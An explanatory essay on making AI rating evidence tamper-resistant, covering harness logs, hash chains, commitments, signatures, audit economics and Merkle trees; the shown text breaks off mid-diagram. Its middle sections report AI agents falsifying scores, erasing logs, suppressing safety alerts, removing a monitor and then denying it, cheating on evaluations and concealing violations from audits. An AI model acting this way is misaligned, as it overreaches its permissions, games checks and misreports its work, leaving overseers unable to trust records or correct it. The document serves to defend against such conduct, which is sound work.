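# Attestation and Tamper-Resistant Evidence for AI Ratings

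## What an AI rating is and who writes the record behind it

An AI rating is a published judgement of how capable, reliable or safe an AI system is. It can be a percentage, a letter grade or a plain pass. Others can act on it without repeating the tests, such as a hospital choosing between two chatbots or an insurer pricing a policy. The rater is the person or body that makes the judgement, and the record is all the evidence the rater bases it on, including logs, tool outputs, test results, timings and scores.

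A language model on its own only turns text into text. Customers usually buy a model inside other software, which adds instructions, filters the output or lets the model use tools. The rated system is the model together with that software, so the same model can earn different grades. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a safety test from an industry association that builds AI benchmarks, the model Mistral Large 24.11 earned "Fair" through its plain programming interface and "Good" with a moderation filter on its output.

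The rated party includes both the rated system and the organisation that operates it or gains from its rating. One term covers both because either may be able to alter the evidence, and someone reading the finished rating can rarely tell which of them did.

### Who wrote the evidence behind current ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies, so it judges rated parties more than individual systems. The institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale technological risks, published the Summer edition in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on the American grade-point scale), OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

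The independent experts based these grades on evidence sheets and ran no tests of their own. The institute's staff had filled in the sheets mostly from the companies' own policy documents, blog posts, research papers, and system cards (the documents a developer issues with a model to describe its abilities and tests). Five of the nine companies also answered a 35-question survey. Some evidence came from outside the companies, including press investigations and scores on safety benchmarks from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety. The institute says it cannot check individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also concedes that it is hard to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little.

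For AILuminate, the benchmark that graded Mistral Large, MLCommons itself sends prompts to a chat system and records the replies. It then uses a set of evaluator models to flag replies as violating its written safety standard. The grade depends on how the share of violating replies compares with that of a reference built from two small open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's violation rate, and "Poor" means more than three times that rate. "Excellent" requires under 0.1% violating replies, regardless of the reference. None of the fifteen systems in the English v1.0 results, all from the 2024 generation of models, reached "Excellent".

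The rater also controls access to the test. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) includes an assurance that no system under evaluation had been exposed to the prompts in advance or had access to the evaluator models. MLCommons now describes the arrangement more exactly, saying that of about 24,000 prompts per language, 12,000 are public for practice and 12,000 stay private for the official test.

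The replies are the only part of an AILuminate record that comes from the rated party. When a reply arrives over a vendor's interface, MLCommons can record the text accurately but must rely on the vendor's claim about which model produced it. This arrangement may also become more complicated. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that would put both practice and official tests inside developers' pre-release workflows and condense the results into a risk label for non-specialists. The announcement does not specify who would record official runs in those workflows.

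Other raters also do their own testing. Vals AI states in *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* that it runs all of its own evaluations. Its index of 6 October 2026 ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, at 68.90%. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, has launched a tracker of 17 benchmarks for how models behave as autonomous agents. Such ratings still seem to be in the minority, at least on safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing.

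Running the test yourself gives you less assurance when the rated system is an agent, because the software that runs an agent usually also records the agent's actions.

### A refund agent under test

In an invented example, a retailer wants a rating for an AI agent that handles refunds. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools. This one can look up orders and refund customers through an outside payment company. A rater supplies 200 test tasks, each with a known correct outcome. Afterwards, the agent's own log shows that it completed 184 tasks correctly (92%) and took no unauthorised action, meaning it issued no refund that the retailer's policy forbids.

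If the log is accurate, the 92% score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 95% with 200 tasks, and more tasks would narrow it. But even ten thousand tasks in the same log would not reduce doubt about who wrote it.

The software that passes messages between the model and its tools is the harness. One task runs like this:

1. The harness takes a task from the rater's set ("my kettle arrived broken, I want my money back"), adds the retailer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of it to the model as a prompt.
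2. The model returns a reply. It cannot look anything up by itself, so the reply contains a tool call: a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case an order lookup with the order number.
3. The harness reads the tool call and carries it out on the retailer's order database.
4. The database returns its output, and the harness copies that output into the next prompt. The cycle of reply, call and output repeats, probably with a refund request to the payment company, until the model writes a closing message to the customer.
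5. Along the way the harness adds entries to the log.
6. A scoring program compares the log, or the final state of the database, with the right outcome and marks the task correct or incorrect.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs short example log entries for an agent that emails documents. A typical entry holds an identifier, the agent's version, the user's account, the tool's name, its arguments and a time. These entries are useful because, as Zhao points out, the record of a run can show what an agent did, while its configuration can show only what it could do.

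Producing a part of the run and writing it into the log are separate jobs, and in the refund test they divide as follows.

| Part of the run | Who produces it | Who writes it into the record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rater | Harness |
| Right outcome for the task | Rater | Rater |
| Standing instructions, tool list, logging settings | Operator (the retailer) | Harness, if the operator's settings include them |
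| Model reply | Model | Harness |
| Tool call | Model proposes it, harness carries it out | Harness |
| Tool output | Outside service (the payment company) or operator (the order database) | Harness |
| Time and order of entries | Harness | Harness |
| Score | Rater, or a scorer inside the harness | Rater or harness |
| Payment company's own transaction list | Outside service | Outside service, in a separate account that the log does not contain |

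The row for tool output is the easiest to misread. A log line with the payment company's answer looks like a statement from the company, but it is the harness's copy of that answer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this point. It labels every passage in an agent's record by its author, distinguishing the agent's own narration, tool output that the harness recorded, and material from a party outside the harness.

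They also examined sixteen agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses, for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None had one. Three kept an append-only log (one that the software only adds to), but the software running the agent wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model judged each framework, citing file and line. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The sample doesn't cover every framework, but I see no reason in the result to expect the retailer's to differ.

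Several parties can record the same action. In Zhao's worked example, three parties keep separate records of one email. The agent logs that it sent the message, an authorisation server logs the permission a person gave, and the mail gateway logs the delivery. Zhao argues that anyone who makes a claim about an agent should name the writers of the records that would settle it, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

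### What counts as editing the record

In their experiments, Dai and colleagues remove an entry from a record, rewrite one, or add one for something that never happened. Such edits can happen during a test as well as after it. For a rating, it helps to also separate them by when they occur, because a method that detects changes to an existing log may not reveal that an entry never reached it.

Some edits happen while the harness is writing the log. It can omit an event, such as a second payment for the same kettle. It can record a changed value, such as a £40 refund when the payment company paid out £400. It can invent an entry, such as an identity check that nobody carried out. It can also stop recording too early, so that the log ends with the agent's last message to the customer even though the agent keeps using the payment tool.

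Anyone with access to the stored file, normally including the operator, can later alter, insert or delete entries. If ten of the sixteen failed tasks are deleted, the refund agent's score becomes 184 out of 190, or about 97%, even though every remaining entry is true. Reordering entries is subtler. If a manager approved a large refund at 10:05, five minutes after the agent had paid it, swapping the order and times of the two entries makes the unauthorised payment look authorised, even though both events took place.

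None of this requires bad intent, since a bug in a harness can drop an entry just as a dishonest operator can. Editing matters so much because a rating is inferred from the record, so whoever controls the record can affect the grade. Easy test tasks and models that behave better when they recognise a test are separate problems, since the record can be accurate in both cases.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

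Most of the technical defences against editing rest on three tools from cryptography. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a fingerprint that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The defences also depend on two other properties. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint (for SHA-256, brute force would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts), and nobody knows how to work back from a fingerprint to an input they cannot guess.

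If the rater takes a fingerprint, or hash, of the refund log on the day of the test, it can check months later whether a file is identical to that log. Hashes also let people compare files without exchanging them. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway computes the hash of each attachment it delivers, and an auditor can match it against the hash in the agent's log without opening the document. A hash is useful only if the person who might edit the log does not also control the hash, because anyone can compute a new one for the edited version. In a hash chain, each entry carries the hash of the one before.

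A commitment is a way to fix some content now and reveal it later. Write H for the hash function, m for the content and r for a long random number. The committer publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means that r and m are joined end to end. Later the committer reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. Since nobody can find a different pair that gives the same c, the committer cannot swap the content in the meantime.

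The random number, r, keeps the content secret until then. If the retailer published a hash of only the number of tasks its agent got right, a competitor could hash all 201 possible answers, from 0 to 200, and see which one matched. Putting r in front of the number before hashing makes that search infeasible. A rater could use the same method to commit to its 200 private tasks before the test and publish them afterwards, which would prove that it did not swap in harder or easier ones after seeing the agent's answers.

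A digital signature shows who vouches for the data, which neither of these tools does. The signer has two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one available to everyone. Signing combines the private key with the data (in practice, usually with its hash) to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches that exact data. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the data, but not that the data is true. If the retailer's harness holds the key and signs a record of a £40 refund, the signature will still verify if the payment company actually paid £400. An attestation is a signed statement of this general kind, and for AI systems the signer is often a hardware chip that reports which software it loaded.

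Signatures can also go out of date. A large enough quantum computer could forge the most widely used types, and recent AI research has added to the concern. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported in December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, which US agencies described as no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency was more concerned about the longer term. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes it calling the AI discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". A US executive order sets a 2031 deadline for high-value systems to move to quantum-resistant signatures. These risks hardly matter for a refund log that a buyer will check next month, but a record that someone may dispute in 2035 should carry a quantum-resistant signature or be re-signed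 before the old type fails.

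## Why the rated system must not be able to edit the record

Learning that a retailer could have edited its refund log tells a rater nothing about whether the retailer did. The argument for caring about the ability anyway has four premises:

1. A record supports a rating only if it would have looked different had the system been worse.
2. A party that can edit the record can make it look the same in both cases.
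3. The rated party has a reason to do that, or may acquire one.
4. The rater cannot recover the difference by reading the record.

If all four hold, a favorable record is weak evidence even when nobody has altered it. The first is close to a truism, though some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. The others hold to different degrees in different settings, and the events of 2026 matter most for the third.

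### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that 80% of the systems a rater sees are good and 20% are bad, and call a record clean if it contains no serious failure. Good systems leave a clean record 95% of the time, since even they fail now and then. Bad ones leave one 10% of the time, by luck. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the rater's confidence in a system with a clean record:

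P(good | clean) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 97%.

A clean record raises the rater's confidence from 80% to 97% because a good system is 9.5 times as likely as a bad one to leave a clean record. If both kinds left clean records equally often, the rater's confidence would stay at 80%, however long and detailed the record was.

Suppose that a bad system, or its operator, can clean up 80% of its bad records before the rater sees them. The system already had a clean record 10% of the time, and cleaning up 80% of the other 90% raises that to 82%. The same formula now gives a probability of 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.164), or about 82%, that a system with a clean record is good. Seeing the clean record has raised the rater's estimate by about two percentage points.

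The table takes 1,000 systems, 800 good and 200 bad, and varies how often the cleaning works. It assumes that good systems never edit.

| Share of its bad records that a bad system can clean | Bad systems showing a clean record | Confidence after a clean record | Confidence after a flawed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 97% | 18% |
| 20% | 56 | 93% | 22% |
| 50% | 110 | 87% | 31% |
| 80% | 164 | 82% | 53% |
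| 100% | 200 | 79% | 100% |

The bottom row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. If bad systems always clean up their records and good ones never do, every flawed record comes from a good system, and a clean record leaves the rater slightly less confident than before the test that the system is good. No sensible rater would grade on that basis, but the row shows what follows once editing is easy.

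A better test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a perfect test gave every good system a clean record and every bad system a flawed one. If bad systems could still clean up 80% of their records, 160 of them would pass alongside the 800 good ones, and a system with a clean record would have an 83% chance of being good. That is only one percentage point higher than with the imperfect test.

These numbers are invented, but a rater could replace some of them with real ones. Running systems with known faults through the test would give decent estimates of the 95% and the 10%. The cleaning rate is much harder to estimate because it depends partly on access (a retailer with the only copy of a log can do far more than an agent confined to one folder) and partly on what the party chooses to do. A party that edits well also leaves little evidence of its edits to count.

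### Who has a reason to edit

Operators have the more obvious motive, because a better grade helps sell a product and can keep a regulator from stepping in. Nagaraj (2026) argues in *Telemetry and Concealment* that firms deploying a model that keeps learning have strong incentives to hide updates that would trigger a mandatory review. Motives can also appear after the test. A retailer that had no thought of editing its log in March may want to in November, when a customer sues over a refund, and it can if the March log is still on its own server.

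Training can give an AI system an incentive that works like a sales target, because developers reward agents for high scores. If an agent can edit the record that determines its score, it can earn the reward by changing the record. In an early case from 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gave OpenAI's o3 model the task of making a program faster. The model falsified the timings that the scorer relied on.

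By 2026 the reports covered logs and monitors as well as scores. METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed their most capable internal models and much non-public information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents actively tried to hide what they had done. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes one of them, in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then removed the evidence of how it had reached its answer. A rater can't infer from a count of incidents how common this behavior is.

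OpenAI itself acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried to erase or modify their activity logs during internal tests, and had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. The failures are mildly reassuring about those logs but less so about logs in general, since OpenAI might well not have noticed a successful erasure.

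In October OpenAI described two coding agents that weakened the systems it uses to catch misbehaviour (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). In one case a researcher had asked an agent to gather employee feedback from a Slack channel and told it not to post anything there. The agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then decided that it did and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

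In the other case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a software setup. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. The first agent passed the job to a subagent with a looser version of that requirement, and the finished work had no monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it hadn't.

Neither agent falsified an existing log entry, so these cases bear on the argument less directly than the August admission does. In the first case, the agent kept evidence from the people who needed it. In the second, new software ran without anyone collecting evidence, and OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent launched something with monitoring off. Either way, a rater would lack evidence, and a missing record is harder to notice than a changed one.

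### Intent, and behaviour that a reward favours

The evidence in these reports doesn't settle whether the AI systems meant to deceive anyone. Asymmetric Security, a firm that analysed how OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites and other public bodies, reported on 1 October that the agents had tried to erase traces of their activity. The firm could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate, according to The Straits Times. Some of what it found, such as short-lived email inboxes, also has innocent uses.

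The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, meaning that they broke a stated rule or took a shortcut the task did not allow. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless does not think the models are trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet for its October cases. It wants to find out whether its agents fail to understand why monitoring matters or have some tendency to evade it.

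A third possibility is that a model learns to alter records through training, without misunderstanding or malice. Training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so if altering records scored well, the model can make a habit of it. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests of ten pairings of model and harness. Agents from every pairing altered the record of their own work at least once when doing so raised their score, although nobody had told them that it would.

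A rater inferring a grade from the record does not need to know which of these explanations is right, although anyone trying to fix the agent or predict what it will do next does. The cleaning rate in the arithmetic above is how often a bad record reaches the rater looking clean, whether the cause is a plan, a habit or a misread instruction. The third premise therefore requires only that something, such as a training reward or a sales target, makes favourable edits more likely than unfavourable ones.

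### Why reading more carefully does not solve it

Asking an agent what it did is the easiest way to find out, but its answer can be incomplete or false. In AISI's tests, the models named their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similar result from a coding experiment where passing the tests could conflict with following the specification. Only 30% of the agents' reports were clear about the conflict, and over 20% presented noncompliant code as compliant.

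Reading a model's written reasoning helps only to a point. Help Net Security reports that some models in AISI's tests wrote almost no reasoning for the step a reviewer had flagged, because a model controls how much reasoning it shows. Others reasoned about whether an action counted as cheating and took it anyway. Relying on this text is also risky because, as *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* notes, citing earlier research, training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent.

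In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a METR post from October, Rein (2026) argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts, reasoning, actions and other outputs as untrusted input, and should protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. Untrusted input is a computer security term for data that a program must handle on the assumption that an attacker may have written it. Web developers take this precaution with login forms without assuming that every visitor is a criminal. For the refund agent, this means that graders can use the harness's log to decide where to look but shouldn't base the grade on it alone.

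Rein also gives the best evidence against the fourth premise. He writes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left a great deal of evidence. In its earlier report, as quoted by Futurism, METR similarly judged that agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment (AI systems running outside the company's control) from an active investigation by the company.

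That is a point in favour of readers, but a rater is in a worse position than METR's imagined investigators, who would have searched the company's whole computer network for something big. A rater often has one log, and changing a grade may take only a few altered lines, such as the ten missing failures that raised the refund agent from 92% to about 97%.

The advantage may also be shrinking. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) used evidence from AISI's pre-deployment tests to report that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

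*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) sets out mathematically a limit that evaluators who watch a model's behaviour can't overcome by reading it better. Any evaluator can tell some outputs apart but treats others as the same. If a model can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, it can imitate a more innocent model so well that the evaluator can't tell the two apart. It can do this even if it isn't cleverer than the evaluator overall.

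Two things can help a rater distinguish a model that is concealing something from the innocent model it imitates. The first is a slip in the imitation, though a slip shows only that the two models differ, which doesn't prove concealment. The second is evidence from a channel the model doesn't control, which rules out a log the model can edit. Editing a log is, if anything, easier than imitating another model, because the editor only has to produce a file, and two identical files support the same rating whatever actually happened.

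*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes such a channel for use during a test and calls it silent monitoring. The monitor watches the agent without querying it or changing its inputs and rewards, and it never writes to storage that the agent can access. Its findings go to the human evaluator by a separate route. This protects the records from the agent under test and from any AI agents that help run the test, which is sensible now that evaluators use AI agents themselves. Silent monitoring requires more computation, storage and review time.

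### Audits of an agent that can conceal

An alternative to protecting the record is to check it at random and punish any misconduct found. In a classic result from the economics of crime, Gary Becker argued in 1968 that misconduct stops being worthwhile when the expected punishment exceeds the gain, so authorities can inspect very rarely if the punishment is large enough. Gans and Holden (2026) ask whether this holds for an AI agent that can tamper with the evidence, in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

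In the model, the agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, and concealment itself reduces its payoff. Agents differ in how much they gain from breaking the rules. The provider, the company that trains and runs the agent, sets the penalty and commits in advance to choosing evaluators by a lottery whose odds the agent understands. Because the provider writes the training objective, it can make the penalty as large as it likes, which no court can do to a person with limited wealth.

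In this example with invented numbers, an agent gains 5 more from a violation than from the authorised action. If an audit occurs, it has a 90% chance of detecting an unconcealed violation. The agent can conceal the violation, which lowers that chance to 10% but reduces the agent's gain by 3. The penalty is 10.

If the auditor checks 20% of runs, an open violation carries an expected penalty of 0.20 × 0.90 × 10 = 1.8 and leaves the agent 3.2 ahead. Concealing the violation would reduce its gain by 3 and carry an expected penalty of 0.2, leaving it only 1.8 ahead. So the agent violates openly, and the auditor catches it 18% of the time.

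If the provider raises the audit rate to 50%, an open violation leaves the agent 0.5 ahead and a concealed one leaves it 1.5 ahead. The agent therefore still violates but now conceals it, and the auditor catches it 5% of the time. Auditing two and a half times as often has reduced how often the provider catches this agent by more than two-thirds.

The extra audits still deter some violations. An agent that gained only 3 from the violation would go ahead at the 20% rate but stop at 50%. This is why Gans and Holden can say that stronger auditing both deters misconduct and leaves the remaining violations better hidden. If a provider's detections fell after it stepped up audits, it couldn't tell from that figure alone whether its agents were committing fewer violations or hiding them better.

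Larger penalties can solve this if some evidence survives. In the model, the required audit rate is the agent's net gain divided by the detection probability, then divided by the penalty, at the degree of concealment that makes this rate highest. In the example, concealment leaves a net gain of 2 and a detection probability of 0.10, and dividing the first by the second gives 20. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing 2% of runs is therefore enough. With a penalty of 10, the required rate is 200%, so even auditing every run would not be enough.

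If concealment erases the evidence completely, still at a cost of 3, the detection chance is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the agent comes out 2 ahead whatever the penalty or audit rate. More generally, the paper states that if an agent can erase the evidence at a private cost below its gain, no combination of penalty and audit rate deters every type of agent. The provider then has to lower the gain from violating (for instance, by giving some credit for stopping), raise the cost of concealment, or remove ways to conceal.

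If nobody can erase the record, Becker's case for rare audits with severe penalties holds again, on two further conditions. The penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward, and the agent must not be able to learn in advance whether an audit is coming. Suppose the agent in the example can find out whether a given run will be audited, but doing so lowers its payoff by 1. It would then violate only on unaudited runs, and finding out is worthwhile unless audits cover at least 80% of runs. Raising the penalty doesn't lower that threshold, so the agent gains most from advance knowledge under the rare, severe audits that Becker's argument recommends.

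The paper's test case is the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents were supposed to exploit designated weaknesses in a security exercise and submit the answer strings they found. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means, but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on how they had got the answers. OpenAI's grader performed no such check. Gans and Holden note, citing the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, that some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands appear to show different actions from the ones they had taken.

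The paper attributes the trouble to the penalty and the timing rather than to editable records. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves, so they gained nothing by stopping, and the worst punishment they anticipated was disqualification from a task they were going to fail anyway. OpenAI had also fixed its grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it.

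A training experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) partly counters the theory. It used audits to feed a more trusted "gold" reward into a model's training some of the time. At the same expected fine, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Severe audits on 2% of cases scored 0.672, barely better than the 0.666 with no audits. When the audits targeted suspicious cases, the model didn't learn to dodge them on any large scale, and the overall audit rate rose.

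The two papers agree more than they first appear to, since both give reasons to distrust rare audits. The experiment's encouraging result on evasion is also conditional, because the audits scored the model's own answers and nothing in the reported design let the model change an answer after giving it. That is close to the case of a record nobody can erase, where the theory also predicts that audits will work.

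An outside rater has less control over the penalty than the provider in the model. It doesn't write the agent's training objective, and it can usually do no more than withhold or withdraw a grade, which limits the penalty it can impose. In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, even auditing every run failed. If the rater can raise the chance of detection despite concealment from 10% to 60%, auditing about 56% of runs is enough. A rater that can't raise the penalty should therefore focus on making sure the evidence survives.

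### Honest systems and reputations

Most rated parties are probably honest, but the restriction has to apply to all of them because even a few that edit their records can let many more bad systems pass. The calculation already assumes that 80% of systems are good and that those never edit. Suppose also that only a quarter of the bad systems would ever edit, and that they succeed 80% of the time. Then 20% of the incriminating records are cleaned, and a system with a clean record still has a 93% chance of being good. But 56 bad systems now pass out of every 1,000 systems tested, instead of 20. People pay for ratings to find the bad minority, which is the group an editable record fails to expose.

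Reputation and legal liability deter companies, and they deserve more weight for an operator than for an agent. Misconduct can come to light because staff talk, customers complain, and victims keep their own records. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's own forensic analysis traced roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the company had called in the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. But reputation deters misconduct only when others can discover it. If the only evidence is a record the company can erase, the company controls whether anyone finds out.

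Agents respond unevenly to the prospect of scrutiny. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a stated threat of review deterred only one of the main experiment's models, whereas one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. Clear rules take little effort to write and raters should insist on them, but they don't guarantee compliance. One of OpenAI's October agents had explicit instructions never to disable the monitor, and METR's report describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after its programmer had told it not to cheat.

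A stronger objection is that the ability to edit a record doesn't show that anyone has edited it. That is true, and it would be unfair to accuse a retailer of fraud because it has the password to its own server. But the argument doesn't depend on such an accusation, because the rater has to assume some cleaning rate and can't estimate it from the record. A rater that reports 97% confidence from an editable log has assumed a rate of zero, usually without saying so.

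The ability to edit the record also hurts honest operators. Suppose the refund agent is good and its log is clean without any editing. If the rater thinks that bad systems can clean up 80% of their records, the retailer gets only 82%, hardly better than if it had never taken the test. Protesting wouldn't help, because a dishonest retailer would say the same thing. Only giving up the ability to edit would restore the 97%. An honest operator therefore benefits from a record outside its control, as long as the arrangement doesn't cost more than the better grade is worth.

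### What financial auditors already do

International Standard on Auditing 500, which governs the evidence used to audit a company's accounts, addresses a version of this question. It treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company. An auditor checking a bank balance would therefore rather get the figure from the bank than from the company's own ledger. The standard allows exceptions because an outside source can be uninformed or biased.

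It applies this preference to every company, including those with spotless reputations, no history of dishonesty and directors who would face prison if they committed fraud. So the precedent applies directly to the objection from reputation and liability. For the refund agent, the payment company is the equivalent of the bank, and its own transaction list shows whether £40 or £400 went out.

ISA 500 lets auditors use information that the company produced, since most audits would be impossible without it, but requires them to evaluate whether it is reliable enough and, where necessary, to test its accuracy and completeness. It also treats internal records as more reliable when the company has effective controls over how it prepares and maintains them. An AI rater who must work from the harness's log can therefore make a narrower demand of the operator, which is to keep the log in a form that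 exposes any later change.

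## Making later changes to a log visible: hash chains, Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A retailer that stores its own log can make later changes to it detectable, and this takes few resources. The harness links the entries with hashes, and someone outside the company regularly receives a fingerprint of the whole log. Without the outside fingerprint, the retailer could change an entry and recompute the hashes without being noticed.

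### A chain of four entries

Suppose the refund agent's log for the broken kettle has four entries:

1. 10:00, looked up the order, price £40
2. 10:01, asked the payment company to refund £400
3. 10:02, payment company confirmed the refund
4. 10:03, told the customer the money was on its way

In a hash chain, the harness computes a value for each entry from the entry itself and the value before it:

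h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i),

where h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. So h(2) depends on the first two entries and h(4) on all four. The harness stores each value next to its entry.

Someone at the retailer now changes £400 in entry 2 to £40. A rater who recomputes the chain gets the stored h(1) but a different h(2). If the editor replaces the stored h(2) as well, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the stored h(3) was computed from the old h(2).

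But the formula uses nothing secret, so the retailer can also recompute h(2), h(3) and h(4), which gives the altered log a valid chain. For a log of 2,000 entries, this takes a fraction of a second. The retailer could also delete entry 4 and its hash, leaving a valid chain of three entries.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a recorder for AI agents by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. With only a hash chain, the checker detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because no later entry contains its hash. These results assume that whoever alters the log leaves the later hashes unchanged. The checker detected none of the ten cases in which the researchers recorded a second, internally valid history that branched off from the original.

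A checkpoint closes this gap. At 10:04 the harness sends h(4) and the number 4 to the rater, who keeps both. If the retailer rewrites entry 2 that evening and recomputes the chain, it will end in a different value. To find a false history that ends in the old h(4), the retailer would have to break the hash function. Once the log has grown, the rater uses the number to find the value to compare. With a checkpoint covering all 200 test tasks, the rater would also have noticed the deletion of the ten failures, which raised the refund agent's score.

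A rater can't tell from a mismatch what the old entry contained or who changed it, and a failing disk can cause the same mismatch as a dishonest manager. Unless the rater refuses to grade damaged logs, then, checkpoints don't reduce the share of bad records that look clean when they reach the rater. If the rater does refuse, an honest retailer needs good backups, because a disk failure could leave it without a grade.

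### Keys that the machine erases

Checkpoints need a connection to whoever holds them. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a scheme for machines that connect only now and then, such as an electronic wallet that a bank inspects occasionally. It protects the entries made before an intruder takes over the machine, even if none of them has reached the bank yet. It works like this:

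1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret first key, A(0).
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a message authentication code over the new chain value. Such a code is a fingerprint that nobody can compute or check without the key.
3. The machine hashes the key to get the next one, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases the old one.

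An intruder who takes over just after entry 120 finds only key 121. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the intruder cannot recover key 120 or any earlier key, and so cannot write a false entry 120 with a valid code. The trusted machine still has the first key and can derive all the others from it.

The intruder can delete old entries or the whole file but cannot forge valid replacements, so the trusted machine detects the deletion when it next checks the log. It also checks for a proper closing entry, after which the logging machine erases its last key, so the intruder cannot make the log appear to have ended early.

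From entry 121 onwards, the machine writes whatever the intruder wants, and Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can change that. Kelsey repeated the point in a 2006 message, writing that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Travis H. (2006) passed the message on to a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

For AI ratings, this scheme is a good defence against an agent that breaks into its harness halfway through a test, but a poor one against the retailer, who controls the machine from the start and can copy the first key before the software erases it. Anyone who can check the codes can also produce them, so in a dispute over a grade, a rater holding the first key could have forged the retailer's log. In the message, Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version based on digital signatures, which anyone can check without being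 able to forge them.

The 1998 paper also says that none of this is necessary if the logging machine always has a reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each entry as it writes it. Most AI tests probably run under those conditions. The paper's other suggestion, which is still useful, is that separate machines write each other's latest chain values into their own logs. If the payment company's log contained the retailer's h(4), someone rewriting the kettle refund would have to tamper with both logs to hide the change.

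### Checking one entry among millions

To check a single entry against a checkpoint of a hash chain, a rater needs the part of the chain between them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimated that this would take about 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their alternative needed 3 kilobytes because it builds on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of one after another.

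With seven entries, the tree looks like this. H2 is the hash of entry 2, and H1–2 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together.

```
                  H1–7
               /        \
           H1–4          H5–7
          /    \        /    \
       H1–2    H3–4   H5–6    H7
       /  \    /  \   /  \
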